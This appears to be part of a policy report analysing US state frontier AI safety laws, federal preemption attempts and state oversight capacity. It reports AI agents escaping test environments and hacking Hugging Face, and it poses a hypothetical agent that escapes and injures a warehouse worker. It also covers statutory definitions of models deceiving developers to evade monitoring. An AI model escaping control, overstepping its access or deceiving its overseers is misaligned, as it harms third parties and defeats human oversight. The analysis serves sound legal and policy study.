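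Internet providers argued that California's 2018 net neutrality law conflicted with the FCC's policy of light regulation. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to make that policy binding federal law. New York went further in 2021 by requiring providers to offer low-income households a plan for $15 a month. The Second Circuit upheld that law in April 2024, in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

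All three decisions came before *Loper Bright*, so states did not need the end of *Chevron* deference to win them. *Loper Bright* mattered later, when the FCC tried to restore net neutrality. In 2024 the FCC returned broadband to Title II, a choice that courts had upheld under *Chevron* in 2016. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, citing *Loper Bright*, held that the best reading of the statute makes broadband an information service. The FCC can no longer regain its authority, or the power to preempt that would have come with it, by reclassifying broadband, and California's law remains in force.

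This is the clearest case of a court ruling shifting authority from a federal agency to the states. It differs from frontier AI in an important way, since the FCC had regulated broadband, while no agency has ever had comparable authority over AI models.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump tried to override state AI laws through agencies after Congress declined to override them. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Commerce Department, the FCC and the FTC to act against state AI laws, and created a Justice Department task force to sue states. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) points out that the order does not itself preempt any state law. A president can direct agencies but generally cannot cancel state laws. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Kansas v. Garcia*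 (2020), saying that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

A leaked draft of the order criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The signed version omitted both passages and named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination (AI-driven decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex or similar characteristics). Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

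### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. The evaluation has no legal force of its own. In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts advised companies that any law the evaluation identified would stay enforceable unless the Justice Department sued and a court blocked it. As of early December 2026, no reliable source had confirmed that the Commerce Department had published the evaluation.

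Federal money depends on the list. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme to extend high-speed internet access. States had planned to spend part of the money, estimated at more than $21 billion, on things other than building networks, but the Commerce Department withdrew its approval for that part in June 2025. The order directs the department to deny this money to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also directs other agencies to look for discretionary grants they could withhold.

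The order connects broadband grants with AI by saying that differing state AI laws could undermine broadband networks and the AI applications that rely on them. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a law that makes AI developers publish safety information hardly affects anyone's ability to lay cable. Congress also set a formula for dividing the money and did not tell the department to withhold it over unrelated policies. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar Department of Transportation condition that required states to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

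States would have a harder case over broadband money. Congress exempted decisions about BEAD from the Administrative Procedure Act and, in suits under the BEAD statute, allowed courts to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that their claim falls outside that restriction. *Loper Bright* offers them little help, because Congress itself limited what judges may review.

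A spending condition can also work without court approval if a state drops a bill to avoid losing money. But it puts the least pressure on the states that matter most for frontier AI. Bullock quotes two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small rural states need broadband grants, whereas California and New York can afford to do without them. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) offers some support for this, suggesting that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws but did not dramatically reduce the number of laws. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted AI legislation that year.

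### The FCC proceeding

The order's greatest potential threat to frontier AI laws is its instruction that the FCC consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are largely reporting and disclosure laws, so a valid federal standard could displace much of them.

The White House probably chose the FCC because it had few other options. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, wrote in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that no other agency had both the power to preempt state laws and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction. Section 253 of the Communications Act requires the FCC to preempt state rules that prohibit, or effectively prohibit, a company from providing telecommunications services. In September 2025, before the order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws might do this. According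 to PYMNTS, a business news site, some companies and trade groups urged the FCC to interpret Section 253 as authorising broad preemption of state AI rules.

A bipartisan group of 23 state attorneys general told the FCC that it would exceed its authority by preempting state AI rules (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations made the same objection, arguing that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to do so (summarised in EPIC, 2026).

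The objection looks strong. An AI model is not a telecommunications service, and a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan does not stop a telephone company from carrying calls. After the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FCC cannot even impose net neutrality on the networks that deliver AI services. Lawrence Spiwak wants federal law to preempt state AI rules, yet Bullock quotes him as saying that stretching the Communications Act this far would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

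A week after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr did not commit to much, telling senators that he would be "open-minded" about the assignment, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order to ban* (2025). Under the order, the FCC's 90-day deadline would start only once the Commerce Department had identified the onerous laws. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the past year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House proposal for legislation and a proposed FTC statement, with no FCC standard among them.

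### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency missed that deadline by more than three months. On 1 July 2026 its two commissioners voted to seek comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

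The FTC (2026) argues that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC argues that a state law can push companies to do this. In its view, Colorado's law could make a developer liable when customers use its product in a discriminatory way, so the developer might distort the product's answers to protect itself. The FTC concludes that federal law impliedly preempts such a law wherever the two conflict.

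The FTC accepts that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. It relies instead on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on natural gas companies. That case is a poor match because Congress had given a federal commission detailed control over interstate gas companies' rates and facilities, whereas the FTC Act contains a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct that has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades.

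Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that the FTC's own position on disclosure undercuts its preemption theory. Sayyed used to run the FTC's policy planning office and supports parts of the statement. The FTC says that clear disclosure can change what consumers expect, so a company could adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law, tell its customers, and obey both that law and federal law. Sayyed also cites *Wyeth* to argue that an agency's view on preemption carries limited weight when the agency announces it outside a formal rulemaking. To bind companies across the country, the FTC would have to use the slow procedure that Congress created in 1975.

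Bullock adds that Colorado's original law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it is hard to see how the law would require a false answer. As far as Bullock could find, the FTC had never before used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

Advocacy groups made broader objections. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accused the FTC of trying to get around Congress, which had rejected bans on state AI laws. EPIC argued that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that breaking one is more likely to be. It also warned that the FTC was discouraging companies from following state law by threatening to prosecute those that did. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), EFF and the two other groups likewise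 denied that the FTC could preempt laws that Congress had left alone. They also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough.

The law firm Arnold & Porter describes a possible FTC reply in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026). The FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act because they pressure developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to users, which makes hidden distortion more likely. But a court would have to accept that a general ban on deception is meant to keep AI outputs free from state influence. The FTC lost a related argument in 1990, when a federal appeals court struck down its rule against certain state restrictions on optometrists. The court held that the FTC Act gave the agency no authority over states acting as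 lawmakers.

By the time the FTC published its proposed statement, Colorado had replaced the law that prompted it, though the FTC objects to the new version too. In late November 2026, the statement was still a proposal, and no court had ruled on its theory.

Even a complete victory for the FTC would have little effect on state frontier AI laws. The FTC's theory covers state laws that make companies change what their systems tell users, and a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident does not require that. According to Sayyed, the proposed statement also exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity.

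### When federal law would still prevail

*Loper Bright* can also work against states in preemption cases. Under the ruling, courts must find the best reading of a statute, which may be that federal law displaces state law. The same rule applies when an agency sides with the states. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court gave weight to a regulation in which the FDA interpreted a preemption clause narrowly, which helped an injured patient sue under state law. A future administration that wanted to protect state AI laws could not count on courts to give its interpretation the same weight.

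If Congress passed an AI law that expressly preempted state law, Turčan's double presumption would hardly matter. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that it does not apply the presumption against preemption to a statute with an express preemption clause, and relies on the statute's text instead. An agency would not need deference either, because Congress itself would have decided to preempt state law.

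A valid federal rule would also override a state law that genuinely conflicts with it. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court blocked state lawsuits over the labels of generic drugs because federal rules required those labels to match the brand-name versions, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warnings on their own. Frontier developers face no similar conflict today, since a company can send an incident report to both the federal government and California. A conflict could arise if the federal government classified a model's test results and a state required the developer to publish them.

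The administration might instead argue that the absence of federal rules is itself a policy that states must respect. The Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for motorboats and decided not to require them, but the family of a woman killed by a propeller could still sue under state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), however, the Transportation Department had adopted a binding rule that deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, and five justices held that a state lawsuit could not take that choice away. A light federal rule can therefore preempt stricter state law if an agency has the authority to make it binding. Trump's June 2026 order on access to frontier models is voluntary, so it clearly does not preempt state law in this way.

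*Loper Bright* did little to defeat the agency efforts described here. The main obstacle to them is the older rule that an agency must get its power from Congress. The FCC's theory is so far from the text of the Communications Act that it would probably have failed even under *Chevron*, although *City of Arlington* would have given the agency an argument for deference. The FTC's proposed statement would not have qualified for *Chevron* deference, because since 2001 the Court had generally reserved it for interpretations with the force of law.

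The end of deference would matter more if an agency adopted a binding rule under a statute that plausibly covers frontier AI. Suppose the Commerce Department revived its AI reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act and declared that the requirement overrode state reporting laws. Without deference, the department would have to persuade a court that the Act authorizes the requirement, and then that Congress intended a federal survey of industry to prevent states from requiring their own reports.

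## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. Their frontier AI laws require developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, follow the practices they publish, and report certain accidents to the state. No state official decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely match those in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of California's law. New York's legislature first passed a different text, which Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto unless lawmakers replaced all of it with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE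 Act)* (2026), Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version with much of California's wording and several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

Illinois was the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's July 2026 commentary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then, which left little time for a fourth state to act that year.

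The three laws differ mostly in their deadlines, the officials who receive reports, and Illinois's requirement for outside audits. In New York, the responsible body is DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
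| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same as California | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to DIGIT | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
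| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large frontier developers |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, for large frontier developers | Every year, for large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
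| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | Attorney general; emergency management agency for registration |
| First public summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2028 | Due 1 January 2029 |

### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, further training that adapts a finished model or rewards it for good results, so a company can pass the threshold by adding a lot of training to an existing model. A company that only builds products on someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

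The revenue test, based on the previous calendar year, then separates large frontier developers from the rest. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

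The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it earned $500 million a year. If it then hid a critical safety incident, it would break all three laws but face no civil penalty under them. A state might still sue it under general consumer protection law, since the three laws leave other legal duties in place.

New York's law covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. A popular chatbot would easily meet that test. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

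### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which has the same narrow definition in all three states. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

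- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful federal government activity.

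A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside evaluators, protects model weights from theft, responds to incidents, and addresses the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which could give New York a better case against a vague framework.

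The company sets the danger thresholds and safeguards in its safety framework without needing state approval. But it must then comply with that framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. These laws therefore make a voluntary safety policy enforceable. The company can still weaken its commitments, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

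Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers already publish much of this in "system cards", documents that accompany a model's release, and all three states accept these as compliance.

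A developer that doesn't release a model doesn't have to publish such a report. Large frontier developers instead send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using unreleased models internally, normally every three months. In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement.

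Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York impose no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

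The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

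This kind of audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it is less useful when the promise itself was weak. A developer could set a very high threshold for dangerous capability, follow its plan exactly and pass the audit, because the act only requires the auditor to check compliance with the plan. The auditor is free to criticise the plan as well.

### Whistleblowers

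California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the frontier law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers, and in Illinois, the emergency management agency. Large frontier developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

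These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a salesperson who came across a concealed accident, would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Illinois amended its general law to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

California's section gives employees more help in court. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), an employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court may also order the developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

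The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law protects some employees who report dangers to public health or safety.

### Penalties and registration

Only a state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, and must go to court to collect them. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so a single fine is small for such a company. Fines for several violations could add up, and the damage to a company's reputation from a public lawsuit over safety could outweigh the fine. The New York and Illinois acts state that they give private individuals no right to sue over a violation.

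New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to pay a share of the programme's costs and to file a disclosure statement listing their business names, offices, major owners and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that neither act lets officials refuse a complete filing because they think a model is dangerous.

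A company that doesn't file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any other liability. DIGIT or the Illinois agency can impose it after its own hearing. *Jarkesy* does not prevent this, because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment's right to a jury in civil cases to state governments.

### A worked example

All three states define a critical safety incident as any one of the following events:

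- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

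Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on computers by itself. The agent escapes from its test environment and takes control of the machinery in a warehouse. The developer's staff notice the escape at 9 a.m. At 11 a.m., with the agent still active, they learn that a machine has broken a worker's arm.

At 9 a.m. the developer may not yet have to report anything. Until someone is hurt, the escape counts as a *critical safety incident* only if the agent deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. The 24-hour deadline applies when such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the danger alone does not clearly trigger it.

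At 11 a.m. the event clearly qualifies in all three states, because a model is out of control and has injured someone, even if the only injury is a broken arm. The agent could still hurt other people, so the developer has until 11 a.m. on Tuesday to alert an appropriate authority, such as the warehouse's local police. None of the laws specifies an agency for this warning, so one call might satisfy all three. The developer would not have to give the warning if it had already stopped the agent and the danger had passed.

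The developer must report the injury by 11 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after learning of it, to DIGIT in New York and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished a full internal investigation.

California gives the developer 15 days from discovery, until Tuesday 16 March, to report to the Office of Emergency Services. That is 12 days after the reports to New York and Illinois are due.

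In its report, the developer must give the event's date, explain why the event qualifies, and describe it in a short, plain statement. California and New York also ask whether the event involved internal use of the model, and Illinois's reporting form includes the same question. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to. None of the laws requires the developer to identify the cause, pay the injured worker or prove that it has fixed the problem.

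The developer's own framework could require more. If the developer promised in it to shut down any agent that escaped, and didn't, California or New York could seek a penalty. Illinois could not in March 2027, because its framework requirement starts in 2028.

State officials must review the reports and may share them with other authorities, but these laws don't give officials the power to order the agent shut down. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California and New York would include the accident in anonymised summaries due on 1 January 2028, and Illinois would include it in a summary due a year later. The public might learn of the accident much sooner from the worker or the press.

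The developer might eventually be able to use a federal report instead. California and New York can designate federal reporting standards at least roughly as strict as their own, and a developer that follows those standards then satisfies the state, though New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Federal guidance can also qualify, even if it is voluntary at the federal level. If California designated such guidance, a developer that chose this route and then didn't follow the guidance would break California law. Illinois accepts only federal standards that also require comparable outside audits, which no federal rule currently does.

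### The 2026 hacks

California's SB 53 faced its first hard test in 2026, before the laws in New York and Illinois had taken effect. AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). By November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

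The wording of SB 53 supports the state's conclusion. The clause on loss of control describes what happened fairly well, but it applies only to loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody was reported hurt. The clause on access to model weights also requires death or injury, and it covers the weights of frontier models, not a hosting company's systems in general.

The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't cover the hack either. Its list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control, but a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The hack resembled the listed conduct but did far less harm.

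The remaining clause, on deception, requires no injury and comes closest to applying. The agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, but the company they hacked was Hugging Face, and breaking out through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception. Their behaviour would also have had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

The exception for tests is a weaker reason to leave the hack out. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, so OpenAI could not rely on it merely because the agents were being evaluated. A test of how well an agent can hack is not obviously a test of whether it will deceive the people running it.

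In the whistleblower sections of California's act, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or property damage, but the reporting sections leave out property damage. A court would probably treat that difference as deliberate, which makes it harder to argue that the reporting duty covers a hack that harmed only computer systems.

The rest of SB 53 could still apply to such a hack. A large frontier developer must follow its own framework, which has to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If the developer assessed the catastrophic risk from that use, it must also send California a confidential summary of that assessment. These duties might give the state some information months later, but they would not give it prompt notice that an agent had attacked another company.

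New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws probably would not have covered the hack either, though New York's original text might have. In the New York State Senate version that Hochul first signed, a "safety incident" had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to injure anyone, and one category was a model acting autonomously. An agent that escapes and hacks a company could well meet that test. New York dropped this definition when it adopted California's.

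New York may be able to fix some of this without a new statute. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could try to use that power to make developers report serious escapes that injure nobody, though a developer might argue that the legislature already decided which incidents must be reported. SB 53 and SB 315 contain no similar general power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, but that review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

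The White House's October 2026 demand for incident reports also covered cases in which nobody was hurt. That made it broader than the states' reporting duties, which were enforceable but too narrow. However, the federal government might not be able to enforce its demand.

### What the laws do not do

None of the three states licenses frontier models or approves their release, and their laws don't set a minimum safety standard or require any particular test. A developer can therefore publish its framework and transparency report, and then legally release a model that independent experts consider dangerous under these laws, as long as it has told the truth and followed its own framework. California's legislature wrote in the act's findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it created no enforceable duty of care.

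New York's original RAISE Act, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, set a firmer limit by barring large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that ban. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

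The state laws most closely resemble the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but they also require public disclosure and make company commitments enforceable. The states have therefore not taken over the kind of authority that a federal licensing agency would have had, and neither they nor the federal government limits what a developer may release.

### California's response

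Newsom moved towards stricter rules after the hacks. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that his order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom cited both AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols and individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Like the governors of New York and Illinois, he also blamed Washington, citing "inaction by Congress".

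In the order, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. The order did not itself require developers to have a kill switch. A California governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but generally needs the legislature to create new duties for private companies. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two laws signed that month. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

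On 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, California's Government Operations Agency released its recommendations. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. As the Governor of California summarised them, the recommendations would have the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, in place of standards the companies write themselves;
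- require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

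These measures would go well beyond SB 53. Under mandatory standards, developers could no longer choose for themselves what to commit to in their frameworks. A shutdown power would let California stop a model, which no state can do under the current frontier laws. Expanded incident reporting could also close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, depending on how lawmakers define an incident.

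All five were still proposals in early December 2026. SB 53 remained in force with its original definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer whose agent hacked another company without hurting anyone would probably still have no duty to report it within 15 days. SB 813 and AB 1405 were law, but they set up a system for certifying safety assessors without requiring developers to hire one. The November recommendations would add that requirement, among other changes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide on most of these proposals.

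## Can states supervise frontier developers?

To supervise frontier developers, a state needs skilled staff, money to pay them, a way to check developers' reports against the models themselves, and legal power to act on what it finds. Without the means to check, a state could miss that a developer had left its most worrying test result out of a report. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help build nuclear weapons, are also hard to assess without classified information. California, New York and Illinois already have considerable legal power over developers, but they have hired few people to use it, and those people have no direct access to models.

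### Staff and money

California has had the most time to prepare, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The governor's budget proposal for the year starting in July 2026 included two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives developers' reports. It also included eight positions and $2.2 million for the attorney general's Department of Justice, which enforces the act. These figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, Cal OES was to have 1,914 positions in all, and it requested $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. In March, committee staff recommended leaving both SB 53 requests open, so the final amounts may differ.

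Two employees can probably keep up with the routine paperwork. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 developers. If that many each sent California a risk summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 60 a year, or a little more than one a week. A serious incident would be much harder to handle, because someone would have to judge quickly whether the developer's account made sense.

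The two employees would have some specialists nearby. Developers and members of the public submit reports through a secure portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to the Governor of California (2026), the state has expanded the center's role as its hub for cyber threat intelligence. The center's expertise should help with an AI agent that hacks a company, but less with a model that gives advice on making a pathogen.

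Cal OES has struggled with at least one complex technology project. It planned to finish a new digital 911 system by 2022, but paused the project in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, criticised Cal OES for failing to explain what had gone wrong and what alternatives it had considered. Reading safety reports is a very different job from building a telephone network, but an office that oversees AI developers will have to ask them similar questions.

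In the same budget document, the Department of Justice expected three new employees working on illegal online gambling to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. By that rough guide, eight people could handle perhaps three to five cases at a time, against companies that can afford far more lawyers. The attorney general could reassign staff to an important case, but the department was also busy with more than 50 lawsuits against the Trump administration's actions.

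New York started later. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He will oversee the act's rollout. DIGIT must also publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

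DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, about seven weeks before developers had to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit and was still hiring staff. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in the office and, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), work on new policy.

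New York has a better way to fund oversight of frontier developers than California does. The fees that large frontier developers owe under the RAISE Act fund the state's oversight, much as banks and insurers already pay for their own supervision by the Department of Financial Services. California's proposal would draw on the general fund, so AI oversight would have to compete with schools and prisons for money. If incidents increase, New York can more easily charge developers for additional staff.

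New York is also funding research. The state university's campus at Binghamton is setting up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. The state's share is nearly 20 times what California's governor requested for SB 53 in a year. However, the center has no power to inspect or penalise anyone. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes a plan to develop tools and standards for safer AI and train people to use them. In January 2026 the university was only starting to look for a leader, so the center may take years to help DIGIT much.

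Illinois has made less visible progress. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a dedicated office, named official or budget for SB 315. The state's emergency management agency, which will receive incident reports starting in January 2027, does have experience with another dangerous technology. It licenses users of radioactive material and monitors the state's nuclear power plants.

### Technical skill

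SB 53 follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and then checks what they disclose. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to carry this out. It argued that California's early decisions would shape its approach for years. The state has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports need attention first.

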